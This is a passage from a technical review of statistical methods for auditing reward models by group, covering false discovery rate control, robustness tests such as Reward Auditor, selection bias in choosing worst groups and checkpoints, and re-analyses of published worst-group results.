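The proof assumes a tolerance fixed in advance, independent pairs, and groups that grow with the test set. In 1,000 simulated audits of an income-prediction model, the false discovery rate stayed well below its 10% target with 100 to 3,200 observations. This held even when Cherian and Candès compared groups to an average estimated from the same data, which the proof doesn't cover. The rate was low partly because acceptable groups are rarely exactly at the tolerance, so their p-values tend to be large.

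Very small groups need a different p-value, because the bootstrap fails when every result in a group is the same. If a model gets all three pairs in a group wrong, the bootstrap p-value is zero, but with a tolerance of 70% the exact binomial p-value is $0.3^3$, or 0.027. When each prompt has several pairs, the evaluator should resample whole prompts, although the argument about overlap then no longer applies directly.

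### Formal findings and early warnings

A company that publishes a list of failures wants few false flags, while a developer looking for problems early may accept more false flags to avoid missing a failure. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026) proposes a separate test for each purpose.

Their formal test compares how well the best-fitting acceptable value matches the data with how well the best-fitting value overall does. They set the test's critical value by assuming a group is exactly at the tolerance, where a false flag is most likely. Combined with Benjamini–Hochberg, the test controls the false discovery rate for groups that don't overlap.

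The screening tests are more sensitive but lose this control. Tang and colleagues divided 1,000 simulated observations among 26 groups, about 38 in each, and set a target of 5%. The table gives results from 100 repetitions with normally distributed data.

| Method, with Benjamini–Hochberg | Any false flag when all groups are at the tolerance | Failures found when all groups are a quarter of a standard deviation beyond it |
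|---|---|---|
| Formal test | 5% | 29% |
| Ordinary t-test | 3% | 25% |
| Screening test | 27% | 32% |
| More sensitive screening test | 90% | 59% |

For accuracies near 70%, a quarter of a standard deviation is about 11 percentage points. So even the formal test misses most failures of that size in groups this small.

Each screening test splits a group into two random halves and uses the difference between them as part of its evidence, but that difference averages zero whether or not the group fails. Under Tang and colleagues' large-sample formula, the more sensitive test, at their settings, behaves like an ordinary test at the 8% level that also flags 5% of the remaining groups at random. An evaluator who wants more alerts would do better to use an ordinary test and raise the target rate, for example from 5% to 20%.

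### Unflagged groups may still fail

In the table of topics, tax has the same 60% score as medicine but isn't flagged because it has only 60 pairs. Smaller groups are even harder to flag. A single exact test at the 5% level flags a group of 40 pairs if the model gets 22 or fewer right. If the model's true accuracy on the group is 60%, ten points below the tolerance, this happens 31% of the time. If the group is one of 20 and has to meet the strictest Benjamini–Hochberg limit, 0.0025, it is flagged only if the model gets 19 or fewer right, and the chance falls to 7%. At that limit, a group with the same true accuracy would need about 290 pairs to have an 80% chance of being flagged.

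To certify that a group is acceptable, an evaluator has to reverse the test and look for evidence that the model's accuracy on that group is above the tolerance. Cherian and Candès recommend stricter error control for certificates than for flags, because wrongly declaring a group safe is usually worse than a false alarm. Their method limits the probability that one or more certificates are false.

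In the example, coding and cooking receive certificates even with a Bonferroni correction. Tax and travel receive neither a flag nor a certificate, so the report should list them as undecided. The correction is necessary because the evaluator names particular groups as safe, and any failing group could receive a certificate by luck. The claim that every group is acceptable needs no correction, as the previous section showed.

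### Demographic audits

Cherian and Candès applied their flagging method to COMPAS, a score that US courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. They tested 48 groups, defined by race, sex and age, in data on 6,781 defendants. The method flagged groups whose members were wrongly labelled high-risk at least five percentage points more often than average, with a target false discovery rate of 10%. It flagged nearly every group under 25. Earlier work had found a disparity affecting African-American defendants, which Cherian and Candès traced mainly to the younger ones.

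Papers that report demographic results for reward models also need to state group sizes and corrections for multiple comparisons. *Reward Model Perspectives* reports 33% and 62.5% for the lowest and highest of ten groups. If each figure came from 24 questions, the model would have 8 and 15 right, and a comparison planned in advance would give a p-value of about 0.04. But ten groups allow 45 pairwise comparisons, and after a Bonferroni correction for all of them, the same gap would need about 63 questions per group to be significant.

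*Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* reports statistically significant differences in average reward between groups, but significance doesn't show that the differences are large enough to matter or that accuracy is low for any group. Average rewards can differ between groups even if the model ranks every pair correctly.

### Reward Auditor

*Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei et al., ICML 2026) tests whether a change in wording makes a reward model less confident in the better response. Confidence is the Bradley–Terry probability that the better response wins. For example, a score gap of 1.0 gives a confidence of 73%. If typing errors in the prompt reduce the gap to 0.4, confidence falls to 60%, although the model still ranks the pair correctly.

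The test has the following steps.

1. For each of $N$ pairs, calculate the drop in confidence $d_i$ after the change.
2. Divide the mean drop by its standard error to get a t-statistic.
3. Randomly reverse the signs of the drops and recalculate the statistic. If the change has no systematic effect, a rise in confidence is as likely as a drop of the same size, so the reversed data are as plausible as the real data.
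4. Repeat this $B$ times and count the $b$ cases with a statistic at least as large as the real one. The p-value is $(b+1)/(B+1)$.
5. Divide the mean drop by the standard deviation of the drops to get the effect size, $\hat e$.

A model fails if the p-value is below the chosen level and the effect size is above a margin that the evaluator sets. With only five pairs that all drop by similar amounts, the observed sign pattern is the most extreme of the 32 possible patterns, so the p-value is 1/32, or about 0.03.

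Zang and colleagues tested 26 reward models on RM-Bench with ten changes to the prompts or responses. Five change the prompt by adding emphasis marks, extra spaces around punctuation, a meaningless username, an irrelevant web link or typing errors. The other five rewrite the responses with synonyms, at greater length, with Markdown formatting, in another language, or in another language with formatting.

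On chat, 22 of the 26 models had a significant drop for at least one change, and 15 had drops for both prompt and response changes. (The paper's text gives the second number as 21, which doesn't match its table.) Translation lowered the confidence of 22 models and synonyms lowered that of 20, while extra spaces affected only three models and emphasis marks only two.

Mathematics and code were much more stable than chat. Of the 260 combinations of model and change, 107 showed a significant drop on chat, 28 on mathematics and 16 on code. Sample size doesn't explain this, since RM-Bench has about four times as many mathematics cases as chat cases, which should make smaller drops easier to detect in mathematics. Drops were widespread on safety.

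Sample size may partly explain another finding, that on chat RewardBench reveals problems in more models than RM-Bench does. The t-statistic equals $\hat e\sqrt{N}$, so the same effect size is more likely to be significant on the 358 chat pairs in RewardBench than on the 129 cases in RM-Bench. But the effect sizes, which don't grow with $N$, were also generally larger on RewardBench.

### What a confidence test gains and loses

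A reward model's confidence can fall long before it starts ranking pairs wrongly, so this test may detect a weakness that accuracy misses. Comparing each pair with its own altered version also controls for differences in difficulty between pairs.

But the test doesn't require a minimum accuracy. A model that ranks 55% of pairs correctly before and after a change passes, while one that falls from 95% to 93% may fail. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, which had the highest average accuracy in the original RM-Bench results, has eight significant drops out of ten in the chat audit, the most of any model. Confidence also depends on the scale of a model's scores. Multiplying every score by ten leaves accuracy unchanged but raises a confidence of 73% to more than 99.9%, so effect sizes are hard to compare between models.

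Reversing signs assumes that the drops are symmetric around zero when a change has no effect. Zang and colleagues found that the drops were often far from normally distributed, and defended their test by showing that it agrees closely with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. But that test also assumes symmetry, so the agreement doesn't show that the drops are symmetric.

The label must also still be correct for the altered response. In one of the paper's examples of added length, the original answer correctly works out that a date falls on a Tuesday, but the longer version concludes that it is a Wednesday. A reward model should be less confident in the longer version.

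Zang and colleagues adapt the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to correct for testing ten changes. They estimate the probability $w_i$ that each change is harmless and replace the limit $kq/K$ with $kq/(Kw_i)$. If rewritten responses usually cause drops, those tests get a smaller $w_i$ and a looser limit. The adapted procedure can find more failures, but its guarantee is weak for so few tests. With ten tests and a 5% target, the proven upper bound on the false discovery rate is at least 39%, even under the most favourable conditions. The actual rate may be far lower, but the ordinary procedure has a stronger guarantee.

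### The link to downstream training

Zang and colleagues also tested whether drops in confidence predict problems in reinforcement learning. They picked five reward models with low risk in the chat audit and five with high risk. With each reward model, they trained one language model on clean prompts and another on altered prompts while encouraging responses in the altered styles. GPT-5 then judged which language model gave better answers on 100 prompts, ignoring style and language.

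The higher a reward model's risk, the less often the language model from altered training won (rank correlation −0.881). The change in the reward model's accuracy correlated only weakly with the same win rates (−0.261, not significant).

This supports the test, but choosing only models from the two extremes inflates the correlation. If the five low-risk models all did better than the five high-risk ones, but the order within each set were random, the correlation would still average −0.76. The models also weren't chosen for extreme changes in accuracy, so the comparison with −0.261 is uneven. The audit and the training both used RM-Bench chat data, so the result may not carry over to other prompts.

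### Groups found by searching

Evaluators sometimes discover groups from patterns in a model's mistakes. Testing such a group on the same pairs used to find it is misleading because of selection bias. If an evaluator examines 200 unrelated groups of 50 pairs, all with a true accuracy of 80%, the lowest score will be about 64% on average. Tested on its own against a tolerance of 80%, that score has a p-value of about 0.003.

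If the evaluator wrote down all 200 groups in advance, a correction for 200 tests is enough. If the evaluator finds groups by reading through errors or running a clustering algorithm, nobody can count the groups that might have emerged, so the test needs fresh data. For very large or infinite collections of groups, Cherian and Candès suggest splitting the test set. The evaluator can fit a regression tree to one half. The tree repeatedly divides the pairs by their attributes to separate high accuracy from low, and its final branches become the groups. The evaluator then tests these groups on the other half with Benjamini–Hochberg. In a small domain, splitting leaves few cases per group. The 160 instruction-following cases in RewardBench 2 would leave 80 for testing, or about 20 for each of four branches.

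Candidate groups can also come from the test data without any reward model's scores. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) had GPT-4o propose surface patterns and write each as a short program that checks whether a text contains it. They used 70% of the data to find patterns significantly associated with the labels, with a Benjamini–Hochberg correction, and kept those that were also significant in the remaining 30%. The table lists some patterns they found in RewardBench 2. An odds ratio of 6 means that the odds of the stated label are six times as high when the pattern is present.

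| Domain | Pattern in the response | Associated label | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | More than 300 words | Worse | 6.4 |
| Safety | Apologetic words | Better | 25.5 |
| Mathematics | "Step by step" | Better | 3.8 |
| Factuality | Markdown section headings | Better | 2.8 |

None of the 95 candidate patterns for precise instruction following passed.

A model that relies on one of these patterns will do well on most cases and fail where the pattern favours the wrong response. The groups to test are therefore the exceptions, such as safety cases where a wrong response contains an apology, or focus cases where the correct response is long.

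The patterns are only candidates, because Ravuru and Srivastava didn't test any reward model on them. A pattern can be strongly associated with the labels without a model using it. In their experiments on judging whether one sentence follows from another, the pattern with the highest odds ratio, 10, had no significant effect on either classifier they tested.

### The worst part of a given size

Another approach needs no list of groups. The evaluator chooses attributes $Z$, such as topic, language and response length, and a minimum share $\alpha$. The evaluator then looks for the lowest accuracy over any part of the test population that is defined by $Z$ and contains at least a share $\alpha$ of the pairs.

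Let $\mu(Z)$ be the model's accuracy on pairs with attributes $Z$. The worst part consists of the pairs with the lowest values of $\mu(Z)$, and its accuracy is

$$W_\alpha = \max_\eta \left\{\eta - \frac{1}{\alpha}E\big[\max(\eta - \mu(Z),\,0)\big]\right\}$$

For example, suppose a model is 90% accurate on 60% of pairs, 75% accurate on 30% and 40% accurate on the remaining 10%. The worst tenth has an accuracy of 40%. The worst fifth contains that tenth and an equal number of pairs at 75%, so its accuracy is 57.5%. For the whole population, $W_\alpha$ is the average accuracy, 80.5%.

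In practice $\mu(Z)$ is unknown, so the estimate takes two stages. The evaluator first trains a model on one part of the data to predict from the attributes whether the reward model will rank a pair correctly, then selects the share $\alpha$ of pairs in the other part with the lowest predicted accuracy and measures the reward model's accuracy on them. This can find a weakness in a combination of attributes that nobody listed as a group, such as long legal answers in Korean.

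If the predictions are poor, the selected pairs won't be the worst ones, and their measured accuracy will on average be too high. Averaging the predicted accuracies instead can give an estimate that is too low, because a model that overfits will predict accuracies that are too extreme.

The result also depends on the choice of attributes. If $Z$ identifies every pair, $\mu(Z)$ is either 0 or 1 for an ordinary reward model. Any $\alpha$ below the overall error rate then gives an accuracy of zero, as does splitting the groups into single pairs.

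## Comparing and selecting reward models by their worst group

An evaluator can compare two reward models by each model's lowest group accuracy, even if the models are weakest on different groups, or by their accuracy on one named group. These comparisons can favour different models.

### Own worst group or the same group

Suppose two reward models have these true accuracies:

| | Law | Poetry | Coding | Lowest |
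|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 70% | 84% | 88% | 70% |
| Model D | 78% | 66% | 90% | 66% |

Model C has the higher worst-group accuracy by four points, but model D is eight points better on law, where model C is weakest.

The lowest accuracies matter to a developer who doesn't know what mix of prompts to expect. On any mix of these topics, model C is at least 70% accurate, while model D could fall to 66%. A law firm should compare the models on law instead and choose D.

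Comparing accuracy on the same group before and after a fix is also the right way to check whether the fix worked. If new training data raised model C's accuracy on law from 70% to 90%, its worst-group accuracy would rise by only 14 points, because poetry would then be its worst group at 84%.

The two comparisons are related. Let $a$ be model C's worst group and $b$ model D's. Model D's lowest accuracy can't be above its accuracy on $a$, and model C's lowest can't be above its accuracy on $b$, so

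$$A^C_a - A^D_a \;\le\; A^C_{\text{worst}} - A^D_{\text{worst}} \;\le\; A^C_b - A^D_b$$

In the example, this puts the four-point difference between −8 and 18. It also means that a model that is ahead on its own worst group always has the higher worst-group accuracy.

Comparing two models on the same group is biased if the evaluator picks that group using one model's scores on the same pairs. Suppose models C and D are both truly 80% accurate in each of 20 groups of 100 pairs. In the group where C scores lowest, it averages about 72.5%. If the models' errors are independent, D averages 80% there and looks about 7.5 points better. In D's lowest group, C looks better by the same amount. If the models' results have correlation $r$, the false gap is about $7.5(1-r)$ points.

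Naming the group in advance or testing it on fresh pairs avoids this bias. Picking the group with the lowest average score across the two models also favours neither model if their scores have equal standard errors, because the chance error in the average is then unrelated to the chance error in the difference.

### Resampling the difference

The bootstrap can give an interval for the difference between two models' worst-group accuracies, as follows.

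1. Score the same preference pairs with both models and save the result for every pair.
2. Draw prompts at random with replacement until there are as many as in the test set. Keep all the pairs from each prompt together, along with both models' results. If the same people contributed many pairs, draw people instead.
3. Recalculate every group's accuracy for both models, find each model's lowest accuracy and subtract one from the other. The lowest group may change from one resample to the next.
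4. Repeat this several thousand times and report the middle 95% of the differences.

Keeping the originally lowest groups fixed in step 3 would ignore the uncertainty about which group is worst. The evaluator should also report how often each group scored lowest for each model.

Scoring two models on the same pairs makes comparing them within a group more precise, but it may not help when the models have different worst groups. Suppose the percentages in the table are scores on 200 pairs per topic. On law, if exactly one of the two models is right on 20% of the pairs, the standard error of the difference is 3.1 points, so Model D's eight-point lead has an interval from about 2 to 14 points.

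Model C's lowest score is on law and model D's is on poetry. These scores come from different pairs, so the difficulty of the pairs does not cancel out when one score is subtracted from the other. Model C leads by four points, with a standard error of 4.7 points and an interval from about −5 to 13. The data show that model D is better on law, but not which model has the higher worst-group accuracy.

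### When groups nearly tie for worst

An earlier section showed that when several groups nearly tie for worst, the measured minimum accuracy is too low, and the bootstrap lowers it further. This distorts a comparison between two models if the ties affect one more than the other.

In the earlier example of a reversed ranking, model A's true worst-group accuracy was five points above model B's, but only model A's groups were all tied. With 100 pairs per group, the resampled differences would average about five points in favour of model B. Running more resamples doesn't help. Larger groups reduce the error in percentage points, but with exact ties the error stays just as large relative to the standard error, so the interval remains unreliable.

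If one group comes last in nearly every resample for each model, the ordinary bootstrap is adequate. Otherwise, a safe interval can combine the bounds from the section on confidence intervals. Let $L$ be the smallest of a model's lower bounds and $U$ the smallest of its upper bounds, with the upper bounds corrected for the number of groups. The interval for model C's lead is then

$$L_C - U_D \quad\text{to}\quad U_C - L_D$$

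For 95% confidence, each of the four bounds gets an error probability of 1.25%. In the example, model C's worst-group accuracy is between 62.7% and 78.5%, and model D's is between 58.5% and 74.8%. The interval for C's accuracy minus D's is therefore −12 to 20 points. This is almost twice as wide as the bootstrap interval, but it is valid however close the groups are in accuracy.

Another option is to use half of the prompts to identify each model's worst group. An ordinary bootstrap on the other half then gives a confidence interval for the difference in accuracy between those two groups, though they may not be the true worst ones.

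Statisticians have also modified the bootstrap itself. The "m-out-of-n" bootstrap draws fewer observations than the dataset contains, so the noise in each resample is large compared with the chance differences between tied groups. The evaluator then rescales the results to the full sample size. Berman and colleagues tested this for the higher of two means, with two settings that drew 7 and 79 observations from a sample of 100. The smaller setting overcorrected when the means were close, and they note that there is no established theory for choosing the size.

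One proposed method uses empirical likelihood, which measures how well each candidate value fits the data without assuming a particular distribution. It first tests whether the means are nearly tied and uses a different cut-off if they are. With right-or-wrong outcomes and small samples, its coverage stayed close to 95%, while the coverage of sample splitting and the hybrid interval fell below that level. The method gives an interval for one best mean, so comparing two reward models would take a separate interval for each, combined as above.

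### Choosing among checkpoints

Developers often save many versions of a reward model, called checkpoints, during training and keep the one with the highest worst-group score. This second selection favours checkpoints that scored well by chance, which pushes the reported score upward.

Suppose ten checkpoints are all truly 75% accurate on the same worst group of 100 pairs. Each score has a standard error of 4.3 points, and the highest of ten independent scores is on average 1.54 standard errors too high. The best score would therefore average almost 82%. With 50 checkpoints, it would average about 85%.

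Checkpoints from one training run share many of their mistakes, which reduces the bias. If each pair of scores has a correlation of 0.5, the best of ten averages about 80%, compared with about 77% at a correlation of 0.9.

The upward bias from choosing a checkpoint doesn't reliably cancel the downward bias from choosing a group. Suppose ten independent checkpoints are all truly 80% accurate in each of 20 groups of 100 pairs. If we take each checkpoint's lowest group accuracy, the highest of those ten scores averages about 75.5%, still below the true 80%. In the previous example, where the worst group was fixed, the reported score was too high.

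Noise also increases the chance of selecting a worse checkpoint. Suppose one of ten independent checkpoints has a true worst-group accuracy of 80% and the other nine have 75%. The better checkpoint gets the highest score only about 40% of the time with 100 pairs, and about 77% of the time with 400.

To estimate the chosen checkpoint's accuracy without selection bias, the developer needs a separate final test set, with prompts and users that played no part in training or selection. In the example with ten checkpoints at 75%, the chosen one would average 75% on fresh pairs. If the developer picks another checkpoint after a disappointing result, the test set has become part of the selection, and the next estimate needs new data. A final test set removes only the bias from choosing the checkpoint, so the minimum accuracy over its groups still needs the bounds described earlier.

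### Evidence from image and text classifiers

Most of the evidence on selecting models by their worst group comes from classifiers, not reward models. An early study, *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Youbi Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021), compared seven training methods on two image and two text datasets, using models that are now old. It tested each method with 50 random combinations of settings per dataset and ran each combination five times.

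Worst-group accuracy often varied considerably across the five runs, with a standard deviation between 0.2 and 7.7 points depending on the method and dataset. The differences among the three methods that used group labels in training were statistically significant on only one of the four datasets.

The researchers normally chose settings by worst-group accuracy on a validation set, which is data held back from training for this purpose. They also tried choosing by average validation accuracy. The table gives worst-group test accuracy, averaged over the four datasets. The second column comes from subtracting the reported losses.

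| Training method | Chosen by worst group | Chosen by average |
|---|---|---|
| Group DRO (extra weight on groups with high loss) | 80.5% | 65.6% |
| Equal group sizes, by discarding data | 78.8% | 68.4% |
| Equal group weights | 78.4% | 61.2% |
| Equal class weights | 76.2% | 63.1% |
| Just Train Twice (extra weight on early mistakes) | 74.1% | 54.4% |
| Ordinary training | 73.5% | 57.9% |
| Equal class sizes, by discarding data | 69.6% | 45.2% |

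Every method lost at least ten points when the researchers chose settings by average accuracy, and group DRO fell from first place to second. Average accuracy has less sampling error than the lowest group score, but it can be high even when accuracy on a small group is poor.

Choosing settings by average accuracy can reduce worst-group accuracy much less when the validation set represents every group well. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) reports a worst-group accuracy of 90.9% on bird photographs with a group-labelled validation set, and 89.3% when settings were chosen by average accuracy. The second version also used reference data built differently, so how the settings were chosen may not explain the whole gap.

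Tuning against validation scores remains common. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) uses an automated search to tune its settings on validation data and reports worst-group accuracy as its main result. Such a search can try many candidates, which increases the upward bias in the selected candidate's validation score.

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested what happens when validation groups are tiny. They trained image classifiers on data with a misleading shortcut, such as a watermark that was usually stronger on photographs of smiling people. Eight of their nine datasets had 200 validation images, with only two in each minority group, so accuracy on such a group could only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

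For seven of the eight uncorrected models, the lowest validation score was exactly 0% or 50%. Their worst-group accuracies on the much larger test sets ranged from 1.0% to 40.6%.

Delzer and Bender then used the validation images to choose settings for several methods of removing the shortcut. Their criterion was the equally weighted average over four groups, not the minimum, but a single minority image could still change this average by 12.5 points. The validation scores were consistently too high and sometimes led to the wrong setting. One method removes the shortcut at a chosen layer of the network. For a hair-colour classifier, the first layer scored best in validation, but the sixth did best on the test data. On a set of medical images, the chosen setting averaged 76.6% across the test groups, and changing one option would have raised this to 81.1%.

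Methods with fewer settings to tune were less badly affected, as we would expect from the checkpoint example. On simple artificial images, validation and test scores mostly rose and fell together, so choosing by validation score still worked fairly well.

Wrong group labels made selection worse. When an automatic tool assigned the groups in the smiling dataset, only 20% of the images it placed in one minority group belonged there. One correction method then averaged 57.0% across the test groups, compared to 68.7% with the true labels. Another of its 20 highest-scoring settings would have done about as well as the true-label version, but the validation scores didn't identify it. The same could happen to a reward model developer who uses a classifier to sort pairs by topic.

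The study trained only one starting model per dataset, so it doesn't show how much results vary between training runs. Its evidence on tiny validation groups is still directly relevant, because accuracy on a group of two preference pairs can also only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

### Held-out votes in the robust lotteries study

A developer can combine models instead of choosing one. In the example with models C and D, using model C for a random 46% of pairs and model D for the rest would give 74.3% accuracy on both law and poetry, which is higher than either model's worst-group accuracy. If the developer knew each prompt's topic, sending poetry to model C and everything else to model D would raise worst-group accuracy to 78%.

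*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea of a random mixture to language models that people compare by voting. A "maximal lottery" is a set of probabilities for choosing among models, such that the chosen model wins at least half the time on average against any single opponent. On pooled votes from the website LMArena, the maximal lottery always chose Gemini 2.5 Pro. The paper's "robust lottery" instead maximises the lowest win rate over possible mixes of groups. When any mix was allowed, it divided the probability among four models.

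The researchers calculated the lotteries from 80% of the votes and measured each group's win rate on the other 20%. They repeated this on 200 bootstrap samples and reported standard errors. On the held-out votes, the robust lotteries raised the lowest group's win rate and modestly lowered the win rates of the groups that had done best.

The original win rates were also inflated. On LMArena as a whole, the maximal lottery's win rate was about six points higher on the votes used to calculate it than on the held-out votes. For the most cautious robust lottery, the gap was about two points.

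Khalaf and colleagues set a good example for comparing reward models by keeping selection and evaluation separate and publishing the size of every group. Those sizes can still make the results look more reliable than they are. The smallest language group, Chinese, has 2,565 votes, but they are spread over 253 possible pairings of 23 models, or about ten votes per pairing. Only five Chinese votes compare Gemini 2.0 Flash with Opus 4. LMArena votes are also anonymous, and the researchers describe splitting the data by vote, not by user, so one person's votes may be on both sides of the split.

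### Reporting models that can't be told apart

An evaluator can give each model a range of plausible ranks, because a single numbered ranking suggests more certainty than small groups can support. A model's best plausible rank is one more than the number of models significantly better than it. Its worst is the total number of models minus the number significantly worse than it.

The table compares the lowest domain scores of six models from the RewardBench 2 results of Malik and colleagues. All six score lowest on precise instruction following, so this is a comparison on that domain. The calculation treats the scores as independent, with 160 cases each, and applies a Bonferroni correction for the 15 possible comparisons. A difference between two models is then significant if it is at least about 16 points.

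| Model | Lowest domain score | Plausible ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 66.3% | 1–4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.9% | 1–4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 57.5% | 1–5 |
| LMUnit-qwen2.5-72b | 54.4% | 1–5 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 42.5% | 3–6 |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 37.2% | 5–6 |

Any of the top four models could be the best of the six. Results for individual cases would allow paired comparisons and might narrow the ranges. The report should say that the top four are not statistically distinguishable, which is weaker than saying they are equally good.

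Someone who has to choose one of two models can still pick the higher-scoring one. If their true accuracies on a named group differ by $d$ and the measured difference has a standard error of $s$, the formula that Berman and colleagues give for the expected loss from picking the wrong one becomes

$$d\,\Phi(-d/s)$$

The expected loss is small when $d$ is small, because a mistake then has little effect, and when $d$ is large, because a mistake is then unlikely. It is never more than about $0.17s$, so with the table's standard error of 5.5 points it is less than one percentage point.

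This limit doesn't hold for minimums over many nearly tied groups, because it assumes that both scores are unbiased.

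## Weighing worst-group accuracy against average accuracy

A change to a reward model often raises its accuracy in one group and lowers it in another. The weight given to each group determines whether the average rises or falls. Suppose a group with 15% of the pairs gains 10 points and a second group with the other 85% loses one point. The size-weighted average rises by 0.15 × 10 − 0.85 × 1 = 0.65 points. An average that weights the two groups equally rises by 4.5 points.

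In general, if a group with a share $s$ of the pairs gains $g$ points and the rest lose $l$ points, the size-weighted average changes by

$$s\,g - (1-s)\,l$$

The average rises when $s$ is above $l/(g+l)$, which is 1/11 in the example, or about 9%. On a test set where the group makes up only 5% of the pairs, the same change to the model would lower the average by 0.45 points. Two researchers who measured the same gain and the same loss could therefore disagree about whether helping the weak group raised or lowered average accuracy, because their test sets contained different shares of that group.

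Weighting groups by size makes sense when the test set has the same mix of prompts that the reward model will see in use. Equal weighting doesn't require that match, but it depends on how the groups are divided. If coding is one of five groups, it has 20% of the weight, and splitting it into six programming languages raises its share to 60%. Equal weighting also gives small groups' sampling errors more influence. With groups of 150 and 850 pairs and 80% accuracy in both, the standard error is 1.8 percentage points for the equal-weight average and 1.3 for the size-weighted one.

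### A random scorer with a better minimum

The minimum doesn't depend on these weights, but it ignores everything outside the worst group. Ng and colleagues tested reward models alongside a scorer that gives every response a random number between −10 and 10, which provides a useful check on this. The table shows each model's lowest accuracy across test sets in which a misleading feature varies in strength. In the flattery test, the feature is a phrase of agreement. In the concept test, the task is to classify shoe reviews as positive or negative, and in the training data the positive reviews were about colour and the negative ones about size.

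| | Flattery | Concept |
|---|---|---|
| Ng and colleagues' method (CARD) | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| An earlier correction (CRM) | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| Ordinary reward model | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| Random scores | 0.49 | 0.49 |

By worst-group accuracy, random scores are better than the ordinary reward model in both tests and better than the earlier correction in one. But nobody would train a language model with random scores, because they are only about 50% accurate on every group, while an ordinary model may do well on most pairs and badly on a few. For example, a model with 90% accuracy on 85% of pairs and 45% on the rest averages 83%, but its worst-group accuracy is lower than a coin flip's. The table has no average accuracies, so readers can't tell how much the ordinary model's accuracy on other groups makes up for its low minimum.

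The ordinary model has an accuracy of 31% on its worst test set, which means it scores the worse response higher in more than two thirds of the pairs. If a developer's prompts all resembled that set, random scores would do less harm.

Like the minimum, measures of bias can favour a model that has learned nothing. Ng and colleagues also measured how strongly each model's judgements depended on the colour and size concepts, and the random scorer was the least biased. Any measure that rewards only equal treatment has this problem, so it should be reported with an accuracy figure.

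### Does the weakest category predict training results?

A developer might care about worst-group accuracy because a language model may learn during training to exploit whatever its reward model judges badly, so one weak category could do more damage than one would expect from the average. Frick and colleagues tested how well different summaries of accuracy predict the quality of the trained language model.

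Frick and colleagues used nine reward models to train nine copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The language model generated 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. For each prompt, the reward model's highest-scoring response became the preferred one, and a response of randomly chosen rank became the rejected one. They then applied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on such pairs without a reinforcement learning stage. Over six days in September 2024, Chatbot Arena users cast 12,190 blind votes between the nine trained models and three unaltered ones.

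The votes gave the trained models Arena scores between 1172 and 1216, each with a margin of error of about 10 points. The starting model scored 1178. Training with four of the nine reward models led to a slightly lower score than that, though the differences are within the margin of error.

Frick and colleagues measured each reward model's accuracy in six categories of human votes: hard prompts, easy prompts, instruction following, coding, mathematics and pairs with similar responses. They rescaled the accuracies in each category to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across the reward models. They then summarised each model by a quantile of its six scores, where 0 is the lowest score and 1 the highest. The correlation between this summary and the Arena score peaked at 0.80, at a low quantile.

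The unscaled accuracies in their tables show the same pattern. The correlation with the Arena score is 0.79 for the lowest of the six accuracies, 0.71 for their mean and 0.65 for the highest.

But nine models are too few to say which summary predicts best. The usual 95% interval for a correlation $r$ from $n$ models comes from

$$\operatorname{arctanh}(r) \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

Converting both ends back to correlations gives an interval of 0.29 to 0.96 for the peak of 0.80, which includes 0.65 and 0.71. The true uncertainty is larger. Frick and colleagues picked the best quantile after seeing the results, so its correlation is probably too high. Six of the nine reward models also come in pairs from the same families, and related models likely share strengths and weaknesses. Leaving out the best model, Athene-RM-70B, lowers the correlation to 0.67 for the minimum and 0.55 for the mean.

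The result also depends on which groups are included. Frick and colleagues' tables include a seventh group, votes in which the shorter response won, which they left out of the quantile analysis. Adding it changes the correlation between minimum accuracy and the Arena score from 0.79 to −0.27, because eight of the nine reward models then have their lowest accuracy in that group. The interval for −0.27 runs from −0.79 to 0.48, so the negative correlation isn't evidence that accuracy on such pairs is harmful.

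That group could arguably be left out, because membership depends on how people voted, not on the kind of prompt. The group therefore collects votes that went against a general preference for longer answers. A rule that favours longer responses matches 59.8% of all votes but only 6.1% of these. If the voters who judged the trained language models also preferred longer answers, a reward model would gain little in this experiment from recognising good short ones.

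Using DPO also limits the result. The reward models' scores only served to rank the 16 responses, so the gaps between scores had no effect. Those gaps matter in reinforcement learning. Razin and colleagues proved that training is slow when a reward model gives similar scores to all the responses that the language model is likely to write. Their lower bound on the time needed to raise the reward by a given amount is proportional to $v^{-1/3}$, where $v$ is the variance of those scores, so cutting the variance to an eighth doubles the bound. A reward model could therefore rank every pair in every group correctly and still make training slow, which neither average nor worst-group accuracy would show.

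Frick and colleagues' experiment gives developers a reason to look at the weakest category. It doesn't justify replacing the average with the minimum.

### Re-analysing PAFO's results

A reward model can also perform poorly for people with unusual preferences. In *PAFO*, Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026) tested a training method meant to help such people without harming anyone else. Their personalised reward models receive information about the user along with the prompt. The method first trains a separate version of the model for each preference group, then trains a single model to reproduce the score differences of whichever version fits the user.

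Personal-LLM, one of the paper's two test sets, has 100 simulated users with 20 test pairs each. Each simulated user is a set of weights on ten existing reward models, and each pair consists of the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring of eight responses under those weights. The minority group is the 15 users whose preferences the fewest other users share, so it has 300 test pairs, and the majority has 1,700. The first two columns below are from the paper, and the others are calculated from them.

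| Model | Minority | Majority | Average by size | Average, equal weights | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, not personalised | 56.7% | 87.9% | 83.2% | 72.3% | 56.7% |
| Personalised (PAFO's starting point) | 70.3% | 89.3% | 86.5% | 79.8% | 70.3% |
| Personalised, extra weight on minority | 73.3% | 90.1% | 87.6% | 81.7% | 73.3% |
| Further training on minority only | 86.7% | 74.5% | 76.3% | 80.6% | 74.5% |
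| PAFO | 75.0% | 91.1% | 88.7% | 83.0% | 75.0% |

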